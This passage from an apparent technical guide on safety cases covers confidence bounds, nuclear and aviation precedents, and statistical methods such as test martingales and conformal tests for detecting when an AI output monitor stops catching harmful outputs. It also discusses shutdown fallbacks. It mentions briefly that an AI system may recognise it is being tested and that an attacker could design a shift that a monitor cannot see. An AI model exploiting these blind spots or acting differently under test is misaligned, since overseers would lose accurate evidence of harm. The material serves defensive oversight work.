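The formula is symmetric in the doubt *x* and the claim *y*, so the result can never be smaller than the doubt. In practice *x* is usually much larger than *y*, so a stronger claim made with the same confidence barely lowers the result. Bishop and colleagues had met engineers who reasoned informally that high confidence in 1 in 100,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. At 99% confidence, the formula gives about 1 in 100, so their figure is too optimistic by a factor of ten.

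The same arithmetic applies to AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a draft safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The draft supports a decision about funding further work and does not yet argue that the agent is safe to deploy. Under the worst-case bound, a finished version would require more than 99.99% confidence in its argument, even if the argument showed no risk at all. Evidence that a flaw in the argument would lead to harm at most one time in 100 might lower the required confidence to a little above 99%, which allows almost 100 times as much doubt.

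### Sizewell B

The bound grew partly out of the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, when the requirement on the shutdown software was relaxed from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The regulators accepted the weaker figure on qualitative evidence, such as the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. The large statistical test that supported the figure came after the reactor was licensed.

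According to Bishop and colleagues, the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000 could claim only 1 in 1,000, to be on the safe side, and then treat that figure as the true value. Under the bound, "reasonably confident" would have had to mean 99.91% confident. At 99% confidence, the same reasoning supports only about 1 in 100. The discussions did not make clear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. The later test was good news about the software, but it could not show that the original step had been justified.

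Bev Littlewood, one of the paper's authors, was among those who argued for making such confidence explicit. A government study group on safety software discussed supplementing the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" with a requirement that assessors be as confident as reasonably practicable. Nobody had taken up the suggestion by 2011. The nuclear regulator's 2006 principles did require an independent assessment of the testing and a check of the finished software by a team independent of the supplier, preferably using different methods. Those rules can reduce doubt but don't quantify it.

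### What a record without failures adds

The bound improves quickly once the software is running. At the start, the worst case puts weight *x* on software that fails on every demand, and one success rules that out. After more successes, the worst case is a failure probability low enough that the software could plausibly have survived so far, but still high enough to add to the risk of later failure. Bishop and colleagues find the value that makes the bound worst and recalculate. The results below are for an expert who began 99% confident in a failure probability below 1 in 2,000.

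| Demands handled without failure | Supported failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 95 |
| 1 | 1 in 330 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,170 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,750 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,980 |

After 50 successes, the most damaging remaining possibility is software that fails about once in 50 demands. Fifty demands are enough to achieve this only because the expert was 99% confident before testing. The 4,602-demand test described earlier assumes almost no prior confidence.

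However long the record, the bound never falls below the expert's original 1 in 2,000 unless the expert also gives some probability to the software having no faults. If that probability is 50%, 100 failure-free demands support a bound of about 1 in 3,600, compared with 1 in 1,860 otherwise. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to defend a belief that a simple, formally verified program is perfect than a belief that a complex one fails extremely rarely. Nobody could defend a belief that a monitor is perfect when it has already missed nine outputs in 999.

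*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that aviation relies on a similar combination of prior confidence and experience to support limits such as one failure in a billion hours, which testing alone cannot demonstrate. If engineers are 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, then after a given number of failure-free hours, about ten times as many further hours are likely to pass without a critical failure. When service begins, regulators need assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, so perhaps 10,000 hours of testing are enough. The growing operating record then supports assurance for the next, longer period.

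This works only if someone notices every failure and the system stays the same. Unlike a crash, a miss by the monitor is easy to overlook, so a month without complaints does not show that the monitor succeeded 6,000 times. The second condition is hard to meet for RobotCorp's claim because the claim covers updates, and the old version's record cannot rule out a fault that a new version introduces.

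### Whether to put a number on the doubt

These calculations need somebody to state their confidence as a number, and safety engineers disagree about whether anyone should. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method that puts logic first, in which the claims beneath each step must, as far as possible, guarantee the claim above it. For example, a step from "we have dealt with every hazard on the list" to "the system is safe" is valid only with a side claim that the list is complete.

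Authors and reviewers then search for defeaters, and refute each one, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt. They stop when they are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision, a standard the method calls indefeasibility. In one example, engineers validated a test oracle, which judges whether a test passed, against the previous version of a system. A reviewer asks whether the requirements have changed since and is told "a little". The evidence is then worthless for the changed requirements, at least until somebody learns more about them. A separate team may also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe.

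Safety case developers assess residual doubts separately, based on how likely each is to matter and how bad the result could be. If a doubt exceeds the threshold for concern, it isn't residual, and they have to deal with it. Small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code-analysis tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

This standard is demanding, and the search it requires probably improves safety more than any formula does. But whether "no credible doubt remains" depends on what the reviewers know as well as on the system. Before the discovery of radioactivity, even the most determined search for defeaters would not have found the radioactive heat that Kelvin left out. The formula of Ord and colleagues is meant to account for what such a search misses.

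The case against quantifying confidence in safety arguments comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they examined twelve techniques, mostly by reproducing the inventors' examples and then varying the inputs. They found implausible results for nine of the techniques, though Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote, incorrectly, that they had found them for all twelve. In one example, a system is safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

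More broadly, Graydon and Holloway complained that inventors of these techniques usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, and hardly ever with a controlled experiment or a historical study. They warned that decision-makers might trust the output because it looked rigorous. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone relied on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

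Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. A case with 0.01% confidence in its hazard list would fail that review, and if it passed, their method would multiply by that 0.01% and give a figure near zero. This answers the counterexamples but does not supply the missing experiments. Much of the protection also comes from the reviewers' judgement, and the number calculated afterwards depends on how good that judgement was.

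*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the method to one fragment of an AI safety case about cyber misuse, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for removing the system. Multiplying illustrative confidence figures for each part gave about 20% confidence in the whole fragment. A more cautious formula, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. For 95% confidence in the fragment, each of its seven components would need about 99.3%. For a total doubt of 1 in 10,000, the doubt about each component would have to be about 1 in 70,000, and the fragment is a small part of a full safety case.

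Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending those two formulas for general use. Both lower the confidence every time an author adds a claim, so a more thorough case can score worse than a careless one. In their newer method, the formula depends on how the claims support each other. For the seven-day fragment, however, they concluded that multiplication was right, because removal depends on revision, which depends on detection. The low result therefore came from the inputs rather than the formula.

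Estimating the inputs is also a problem. The AI study tried using language models instead of the human experts who would normally do this. That makes the process easier to repeat, but models that share a mistaken belief will reproduce the same error. Some doubts can't be estimated at all. The fragment relies on monitoring after release because nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined. The monitoring may be too slow, and assessing that doubt would require estimating the damage from those same attacks. The study also cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

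Past disasters support both sides of the debate over putting numbers on risk. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby use *Challenger* as an example of numbers that suppressed judgement. But they also cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, so leaving out numbers does not prevent misunderstanding.

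A sensible compromise is to use estimates of doubt to limit what a safety case promises, but not to justify release. Nobody can say whether the doubt about a typical AI safety case is 1% or 5%, so a calculated confidence of 97.3% is a poor reason to release a system. But either level of doubt is too high to support a promise of one-in-a-million risk without separate evidence about what happens if the case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend numbers mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where to focus effort, and they kept logical review as the primary test in the 2026 revision of *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

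### Objections to counting the doubt

The method does not forbid everything that lacks a certain safety argument. The formula produces a probability, which a decision-maker still has to weigh against the stakes and the alternatives. Few companies would withdraw the monitor because they expected 2.8 misses a day instead of two. A critic may object that the method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so refraining from dropping one is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel. This reply is weaker for technologies where people have described a mechanism, since the possibilities may no longer balance.

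Price discusses the same objection in the debate over AI and human extinction, and says that any practical reply must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the probabilities claimed in that debate are far from tiny. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed could meet that limit only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 such flaws led to disaster.

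Another complaint is that nobody knows P(not *A*) or P(*X* | not *A*). Price replies that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Ord and colleagues suggest working backwards from the risk that people would accept to the beliefs they would need to hold. They did this in 2008 for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%.

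They argued that the safety report should not settle the question, because nobody had made the case for a lower figure. They did not claim that the real figure was higher. A physicist may think 0.15% is far too high, and could be right, but the reason for thinking so belongs in the safety case.

Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reported figures at face value, the report's estimate of one in a billion still rises a hundredfold, to about one in ten million.

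### When a second argument helps

Another argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt but never eliminate it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments in their 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole. Each covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate immediately. If those theories are wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If that is wrong too, either a neutral black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or black holes like it would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

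How much this helps depends on how the failures are related. The chance that two arguments are both flawed is

P(first flawed) × P(second flawed | first flawed).

If two safety arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If a flaw in the first raises the chance of a flaw in the second to 10%, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000.

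Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from analysis of its text. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. If the engineers are only 90% confident that the methods are diverse and independent enough, their overall confidence falls to 99.5% × 90%, or about 89.5%.

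That is less than the 95% they had from testing alone, so adding good evidence appears to have lowered the figure. The multiplication treats a failure of independence as if it destroyed all the support. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, the engineers would still have their 95% from testing, which is also the result of the paper's own formula for overlapping evidence. If independence is the only thing in doubt, the weighted average is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. A mistake like this in a worked example by two leading specialists lends some support to Graydon and Holloway's argument.

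In practice, the kind of second argument matters more than the formula. For the monitor, a second engineer who recalculates the threshold would catch a coding error but would still assume exchangeability. Having staff read a random sample of current traffic removes the need to assume that new outputs resemble old ones, but if the staff use the same labelling guide, they will overlook the same subtle harms. The earlier capability-limited argument, that the AI system cannot write working weapon instructions, depends on neither exchangeability nor the labelling guide, so it would fail for different reasons.

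Ord and colleagues recommend independently replicating calculations, using separate theories and models to predict the same risk, and having a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" assesses it objectively. These measures help only to the extent that the people and evidence differ. If one team builds two arguments from the same 999 outputs, to the same deadline, the arguments can fail together even if they look different on paper.

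## How to detect that an assumption has broken

Authors settle second arguments and allowances for doubt before release. Once the system is running, it produces new data every day that may show an assumption has failed. Operators can check the inputs, track the losses, or test the assumption itself.

### Inputs, losses and assumptions

The monitor's inputs are the easiest to watch. They are the AI system's outputs, harmful or not. Software can compare their length, language and suspicion scores with those from the calibration period within minutes, without anyone labeling them. But many changes in the inputs are harmless, and some harmful changes barely affect the inputs.

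The loss is the quantity that the safety claim limits. For the monitor, the loss is the harmful outputs it misses, and staff can count these only by finding out which outputs were harmful. If the miss rate is clearly above 1%, the claim is false, whatever the cause.

Staff can also test exchangeability by ranking the suspicion score of each harmful output they find among the 999 calibration scores. Every rank should be equally likely, so if most new outputs fall in the bottom quarter, the assumption is probably false, even if the monitor blocked them all. Such a pattern would be an undercutting defeater, whereas a high miss rate is a rebutting one.

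### Betting against the assumption

A test martingale is a running score that stays small if an assumption holds and tends to grow if the assumption fails in a way the test can detect. It is easiest to understand as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the assumption.

Suppose the gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each harmful output that staff audit. Each output the monitor missed multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3.45, and each one it caught multiplies it by 0.9753. At a true miss rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3.45 + 0.99 × 0.9753, which rounds to 1, so the bet is fair. At a lower miss rate, the gambler loses on average. Steady growth in wealth is therefore evidence that the miss rate is above 1%.

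Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the bets are fair or worse, the chance of a gambler's wealth ever reaching *c* times the starting stake is at most 1/*c*. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and plans to stop on reaching 100, and let *q* be the chance of getting there. The plan yields an average of at least 100*q*, but fair bets cannot raise average wealth above 1, so *q* is at most 1%. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding while the miss rate stays within its limit. The chance that a given alarm is false is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely a real change was.

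The inequality is useful because it limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. The earlier rule, which suspended the claim after seven misses in one day, gives a false alarm on about one day in 230, so the chance of at least one in a year is 80%. With a test martingale, staff can check the wealth every hour for ten years and the chance of a false alarm is still at most 1%.

### Ten days to an alarm

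Suppose, as before, that a new kind of harmful output raises the miss rate from 1% to 3.45%. The bet just described is then the best possible one, because its multipliers are the ratios of the new probabilities to the old. Wealth grows by multiplication, so its logarithm grows by addition, and the average gain per audited output is

0.0345 × ln 3.45 + 0.9655 × ln 0.9753 ≈ 0.0185.

To reach 100, the logarithm has to rise by ln 100, or 4.61. At 0.0185 per harmful output, that takes about 250 harmful outputs, or ten days if staff audit 25 a day. In those ten days the monitor passes about 69 harmful outputs instead of 20. Chance can easily make the wait a week shorter or longer.

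| New miss rate | Audited harmful outputs needed | Time at 25 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | About 4,200 | 168 days |
| 3.45% | About 250 | 10 days |
| 6% | About 80 | 3 days |
| 40% | About 4 | Less than a day |

Each row assumes a gambler who knows the new miss rate in advance, but a real gambler has to guess it. A gambler whose bet is designed for 3.45% would lose wealth in the long run if the true rate were 1.5%, because the logarithm of their wealth would fall on average. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) sizes each bet from the losses so far. The gambler bets more when the average loss is further above the target, and more still if the losses have varied little. Each bet remains fair because it uses only past losses.

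The choice of limit matters too. Nearly half of monitors calibrated by the conformal rule have a miss rate above 1% from the start. A test against 1% will eventually sound an alarm for most of them because their miss rates are too high, even if nothing has shifted. To look for a shift, staff could instead test against 1.57%, the rate that only one monitor in 20 exceeds by bad luck. The best bet would then need about 540 audited outputs, or 22 days, to detect a rise to 3.45%.

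### A change after a long quiet period

The ten-day figure also assumes that the betting begins when the miss rate changes. A gambler who starts earlier loses money while the monitor is working well. With the bet above, 100 quiet days would reduce the gambler's wealth to less than a trillionth of the original stake. Winning that back would add 67 days to the original ten, so the alarm would sound 77 days after the change.

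In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) measured this effect in an existing method. Its median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations. Their remedy is to divide the initial stake among many gamblers who start at different times and hold cash until then. Suppose 100 gamblers each receive 1% of the stake and one starts every day. The gambler who starts on the day of the change has lost nothing, but has to multiply that 1% by 10,000 to bring the total to 100 times the initial stake. That takes about 500 audited outputs, or 20 days. The combined bets are still fair, so Ville's inequality still applies.

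In tests on simulated data and corrupted photographs, this approach detected shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations two to five times faster than the older methods did. Liu and colleagues also prove that any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must take longer to detect later shifts. The added delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

### Reading what the monitor let through

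These figures apply only if the audited outputs are a random sample of all harmful outputs, including those the monitor did not flag. If staff read only blocked outputs, they will never find a miss. The gambler's wealth will fall by 2.5% with each audited output, to 0.2% of its starting value after 250, and the record will look better each day however many harmful outputs are getting through.

Staff have to read a random eighth of all traffic to find 25 of the day's 200 harmful outputs. If one output in 100 is harmful, that means reading 2,500 outputs a day. They could read fewer by concentrating on outputs that score just below the threshold, provided they weight each miss to allow for its chance of selection. A miss from the lightly sampled remainder then counts heavily, which makes the evidence noisier. Using test prompts instead of real traffic would take less work, but a capable AI system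 may recognise that it is being tested. In some other applications, such as lending, staff learn the outcome only for cases that the system let through, which limits what they can do after an alarm.

### Two methods and the labels they need

People soon ignore an alarm that responds to every harmless change, so Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to adapt to mild shifts and sound an alarm only when it cannot. It runs two tests at once. One uses only the inputs. The other also needs the correct answer for each case, because it ranks each new prediction error among the calibration errors. When the input test detects a change, WATCH starts to reweight the calibration cases to resemble the new inputs, using the correction for known shifts described earlier. If the ranking test still reaches its alarm level, the reweighting has failed.

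If both tests detect a change, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to work. If only the ranking test does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. In a trial on medical-spending data, a shift in the inputs made ordinary conformal prediction slightly more reliable. A standard ranking test still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not.

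Timans and colleagues track only the loss. Their method also needs a label at every step, but assumes only that the loss is bounded. The shift can be sudden or gradual and can affect inputs, labels or both. In one test, they trained a classifier on 11 years of satellite images and monitored it over the following five. Their method detected excess errors sooner than the other methods that controlled false alarms. A plain running average of the losses reacted faster, but rejected some settings that were still within their limits.

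| | WATCH | Timans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it watches | Inputs, and the ranks of prediction errors | The loss |
| Labels needed | None for the input test, one per case for the ranking test | One per case |
| What it promises | A limited chance of ever sounding a false alarm, if the reweighting is accurate and inputs relate to answers as before | A limited chance of ever sounding a false alarm while the expected loss stays within its target |
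| What an alarm means | Reweighting can't restore the guarantee | The expected loss has exceeded its target |

Ranking can be much faster, because unusually large errors count as evidence before they cause a failure. Across three datasets, the ranking tests took an average of 115 to 192 observations to detect a harmful change, while a test that bet on coverage failures took 475 to 813. Much of this advantage disappeared when Prinster and colleagues compared versions with a weaker guarantee, which limits only how often false alarms occur on average. On bicycle-rental data, those versions were equally fast.

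Ranking detects a broken assumption more slowly when only a few cases are affected. Only 5% of the monitor's harmful outputs are of the new kind, so even if all of them scored lower than every old output, the average percentile rank would fall only from 50% to 47.5%. The best bet on that average would need more than 1,300 audited outputs, about five times as many as a bet on misses.

WATCH also illustrates the doubt about arguments discussed in the previous section. The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption that its main theorem needs, that new cases do not depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, with a three-observation counterexample. The assumption holds in the setting that WATCH tests for, so the correction doesn't affect its experiments. For the monitor, the loss is the better primary test because the safety claim is about misses.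 A ranking test can run on the same audited outputs with almost no extra work.

### A large shift that the test cannot see

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that ranking tests can also fail completely. In its simulation, a forecaster predicts *y* from *x*. Both average 0 at first, and the best forecast of *y* is half of *x*. After 10,000 cases, both averages jump to 2. When *x* is 2, the forecaster expects *y* to be 1, but it is typically 2, so the errors grow. Over the next 10,000 cases, the gambler's wealth passes 10^255.

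In a second run, the average of *x* jumps to 20 and the average of *y* to 10. This shift is so much larger that the old and new data form two separate clusters on a graph. But the average of *y* is still half the average of *x*, so the forecasts are as accurate as before, the ranks of the errors stay uniform, and the wealth never grows much. No other way of betting on those ranks would have detected the shift. The forecaster was using the best possible score for prediction, so the test could not detect a change that left the predictions intact.

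The change that the test missed does not affect a claim about coverage. If the safety case promises that 90% of the forecast ranges contain the true value, 90% still do, and the ranges are no wider than before.

Other safety claims have no such protection. Suppose *x* is the load on a bridge and *y* is how far the bridge sags. After the second shift, the forecasts of sagging are still excellent, but the bridge may be about to collapse. The monitor could have a similar problem if harmful outputs rose from 200 a day to 2,000 while their suspicion scores kept the same distribution. It would still miss 1% of them, but that would be 20 a day instead of two. If weapon instructions replaced insults without any change in the scores, the miss rate would also stay the same, but each miss could do more harm. Staff therefore need to watch the number and severity of harmful outputs as well as the miss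 rate.

A different score can expose the shift. In the simulation, a score based on each point's distance from the centre of the old data would have detected it at once. But running several tests requires a stricter alarm level for each, and there may still be shifts that none of them can detect. Hallberg Szabadváry adds that an attacker who knows the score and the original data might be able to design such a shift. How often such shifts can occur with the scores that practical models use is an open question.

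### Alarms that do not measure harm

Tests on inputs have the opposite weakness. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight models that classified supply-chain records, for example by payment terms or shipping conditions. The models were trained on data from before February 2020 and calibrated on the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, with a 90% coverage target. Lee then tested all eight on data from the same period of disruption, from July 2020 onwards. Coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms but stayed at 99.9% for the sales office responsible.

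Three standard shift indicators fired on all eight tasks, but their values had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. The study counted one of them, the population stability index, as firing above 0.002 rather than the usual 0.1, so its eight alarms mean little. The low correlation is more informative because it does not depend on a threshold, though eight tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

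The models' structure predicted the loss of coverage better than the size of the shift did. Two of the three models that failed worst relied mainly on the sales document number, and the old and new data shared only about 2% of those numbers. The share of a model's feature importance held by its top feature correlated with the loss of coverage at 0.83, and at 0.85 once Lee added eight datasets from other fields. The relationship was much weaker for random forests and neural networks. Lee derived the proposed danger level, a 40% share, from the original eight tasks, so it needs testing elsewhere.

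A change in the monitor's inputs is a good reason to audit more outputs. If staff audited 100 harmful outputs a day instead of 25, they could detect a 3.45% miss rate in two and a half days. They could not tell from the change in inputs whether the miss rate was 1% or 40%.

### Tests with assumptions of their own

A ranking test ranks each new case against a reference set, and in the classic design the case then joins that set. After a shift, cases of the new kind therefore accumulate in the set, and later ones look normal beside them. Kuang and Xia (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that this makes early shifts the hardest to detect, because the new cases soon make up much of the set. If the monitor's staff added 25 audited outputs a day to the original 999, outputs from after the change would make up half the set within 40 days.

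Keeping the same 999 outputs throughout avoids this contamination but creates another problem. If those outputs happened to score unusually high, later outputs would tend to rank low, and a gambler who noticed could grow rich although nothing had changed. The method that Liu and colleagues build on corrects for this by deducting from every bet an amount proportional to the possible error in the reference set. In the method's simplest form, with 999 cases and 95% confidence, the allowance for error is 4.3 percentage points. The monitor's new outputs lower the average place by at most 2.5 points, so the deduction would exceed the winnings and only luck could set off the alarm.

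Kuang and Xia calculate the exact odds instead. The 999 calibration scores leave 1,000 gaps, counting the two ends, and the first new output is equally likely to fall into any of them. A gap that has received an output is probably wider than average, so the next output is twice as likely to fall there as into any particular empty gap. In general, the chance that new output number *t* falls into a given gap is

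(1 + earlier new outputs in that gap) / (999 + *t*).

Bets at these odds are fair without a tax, but the gambler still has to choose what to bet on. A bet that new scores will rank lower overall wins nothing if they spread out equally in both directions, so Kuang and Xia divide the stake between that bet and one on extreme scores. They also prove that a fixed number of calibration cases caps the power of any test that works for every distribution, because a fixed set, such as the 999 outputs here, contains limited information about what counts as normal.

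Overlapping data can also cause false alarms. Han and colleagues studied models that forecast 96 time steps ahead and are scored at every step, so two consecutive scores share 95 of their 96 true values. In a simulation in which nothing changed, a test martingale should have reached its alarm level in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It did so in 2 or 3 runs with independent data, but in 58 or 59 with overlapping data. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the false-alarm guarantee in the simulation.

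If one user repeats a successful request four times, the near-identical outputs could set off the monitor's alarm, because four misses in a row multiply the gambler's wealth by about 142. That user deserves attention, but the alarm would be weak evidence about the miss rate for everyone else. Staff could audit at most one output per user or per prompt, but the claim would then have to be stated in the same unit.

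Updates can hide a real change as well. In the same study, a model that kept adjusting to new data adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal. The original model, left unadjusted, still had high errors, which could have supported a later alarm. A company that recalibrates its monitor every month should therefore keep the first version running on the audited outputs for comparison.

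### Assumptions about software and machines

Many assumptions in a safety case are not about the distribution of data. A proof that a controller is safe, for example, might assume a range of starting positions or a limit on sensor error. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic scheme, in which engineers prove before release that the guarantee holds if the assumption does, and add software that checks the assumption during use. This gives the two-part promise described earlier, with an alarm if the assumption is false.

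Their example is a program that adds up the distance along a route. Each line of its input should contain a time, a latitude and a longitude. The researchers compared two versions. One reads number by number. If a new sensor adds altitude to each line, this version mistakes the altitude for the next line's time, the values stop making sense, and the alarm sounds. The other version reads line by line and ignores the altitude. But if the line breaks disappear, it treats the whole route as one line, uses only the first point and reports the wrong distance without an alarm.

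The alarm fails in that case because it checks only the values the program has read. Checking the AI system's version by name fails in a similar way if the supplier updates the model without changing the name. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest adding information that would expose the error, such as the total number of points at the end of the file. For the AI system, staff could send a fixed set of prompts every day and compare the answers with stored ones.

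Often a check can give only a probability that an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that builds a separate monitor for each assumption, adjusts its output to match how often the assumption really held, and combines the resulting probabilities. If safety requires two assumptions with probabilities of 95% and 90%, multiplying gives 85.5%. That is exact if the assumptions are independent. Otherwise the true figure lies between 85% and 90%, so the product overstates it by at most half a percentage point. Assuming independence is riskier for backups. If a system needs only one of two sensors, and they work with probabilities of 95% and 90%, independence gives a 99.5% chance that at least one works. If the sensors tend to fail together, that chance could be as low as 95%.

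If the proof is sound, the chance of safety is at least the chance that all the assumptions hold. It may be much higher, because a system can stay safe after an assumption has failed. Low confidence in the assumptions is a useful warning only if their failure usually leads to harm, so Ruchkin and colleagues require assumptions that are relevant to safety as well as sufficient for the proof.

The method was tested on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, each with two assumptions. For the car, the individual monitors gave a safe case higher confidence than an unsafe one 70% and 67% of the time, and the product of their confidences did so 78% of the time. For the underwater vehicle, the product reached 82%, only slightly better than the best single monitor at 80%. In both systems, the product overstated the chance of safety by up to about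 18 percentage points. Two other, more cautious ways of combining the monitors removed the overstatement in one system but not in the other. The combined confidence can help decide when to hand over to a backup controller, but it is too rough to use in a safety case as the probability that the system is safe.

### Measurements that can refute a claim

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to connect field measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to correct the safety case. A camera's rate of missed pedestrians is not an indicator without a threshold, because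 the rate alone doesn't show whether 1% is good enough. A measure of how smoothly the car corners isn't an indicator unless some safety claim depends on it.

Some violations can be detected only in data from a whole fleet, not from any individual car. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not refute the claim, because it may be the one allowed. But five incidents in 100 million kilometres of fleet driving would be strong evidence against the claim, since at the permitted rate there would be five or more only about once in 270 times.

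"Refute" is slightly too strong for statistical claims. The monitor's seven-miss rule is an indicator in this sense, but it sometimes contradicts a true claim. A test martingale can serve as a better indicator, with the gambler's wealth as the measurement and 100 as the threshold. The chance that it ever contradicts a true claim has a known limit.

A claim can be false even when its indicator looks fine. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out that a large safety case also has too many claims for each to have an indicator. They distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. For the monitor, a leading indicator might be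 the share of harmful outputs that score only just above the threshold.

A set of indicators rests on its own argument, and Ratiu and colleagues propose further indicators to test that argument. One fires when an accident occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator. Another fires when an indicator is violated again before staff have finished analysing its last violation, a sign that they can no longer keep up and need to take immediate precautions. A third fires when violations continue after the developer has supposedly fixed the cause. The proposal is untested, and the first of these indicators can fire only after an accident.

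## What the system should do after an alarm

An alarm reduces harm only when someone acts on it. The company should choose its fallback (the promised response to a false or doubtful assumption) before release, when nobody is under pressure to keep a live service running. The monitor has several possible fallbacks, and each works only under its own condition.

| Fallback | What the company would do | Condition for it to work |
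|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Lower the threshold and block more outputs | The harmful outputs getting through score close to the threshold |
| Hand over to a person | Send doubtful outputs to reviewers | There are enough reviewers, and they recognize the harm |
| Switch to a simpler system | Reply from a list of approved answers | The approved answers are safe in any conversation |
| Restrict use | Turn off one type of task | Staff know which type brought the new outputs |
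| Stop | Shut down the AI system | Nobody depends on it from hour to hour |
| Withdraw the claim | Tell client firms that the 1% no longer applies | The firms can protect themselves or do without the system |

The company can combine these. If it only withdraws the claim, the monitor will go on passing 6.9 harmful outputs a day.

### Monitor, switch and backup

Control engineers have worked out in the most detail how to switch to a simpler system, an approach they call runtime assurance. Its usual form is the Simplex architecture, which dates from 1998. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 as using "simplicity to control complexity". The architecture was first meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).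 The new controller performs well, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe, so a simple, trustworthy controller stands by and a monitor switches control between the two.

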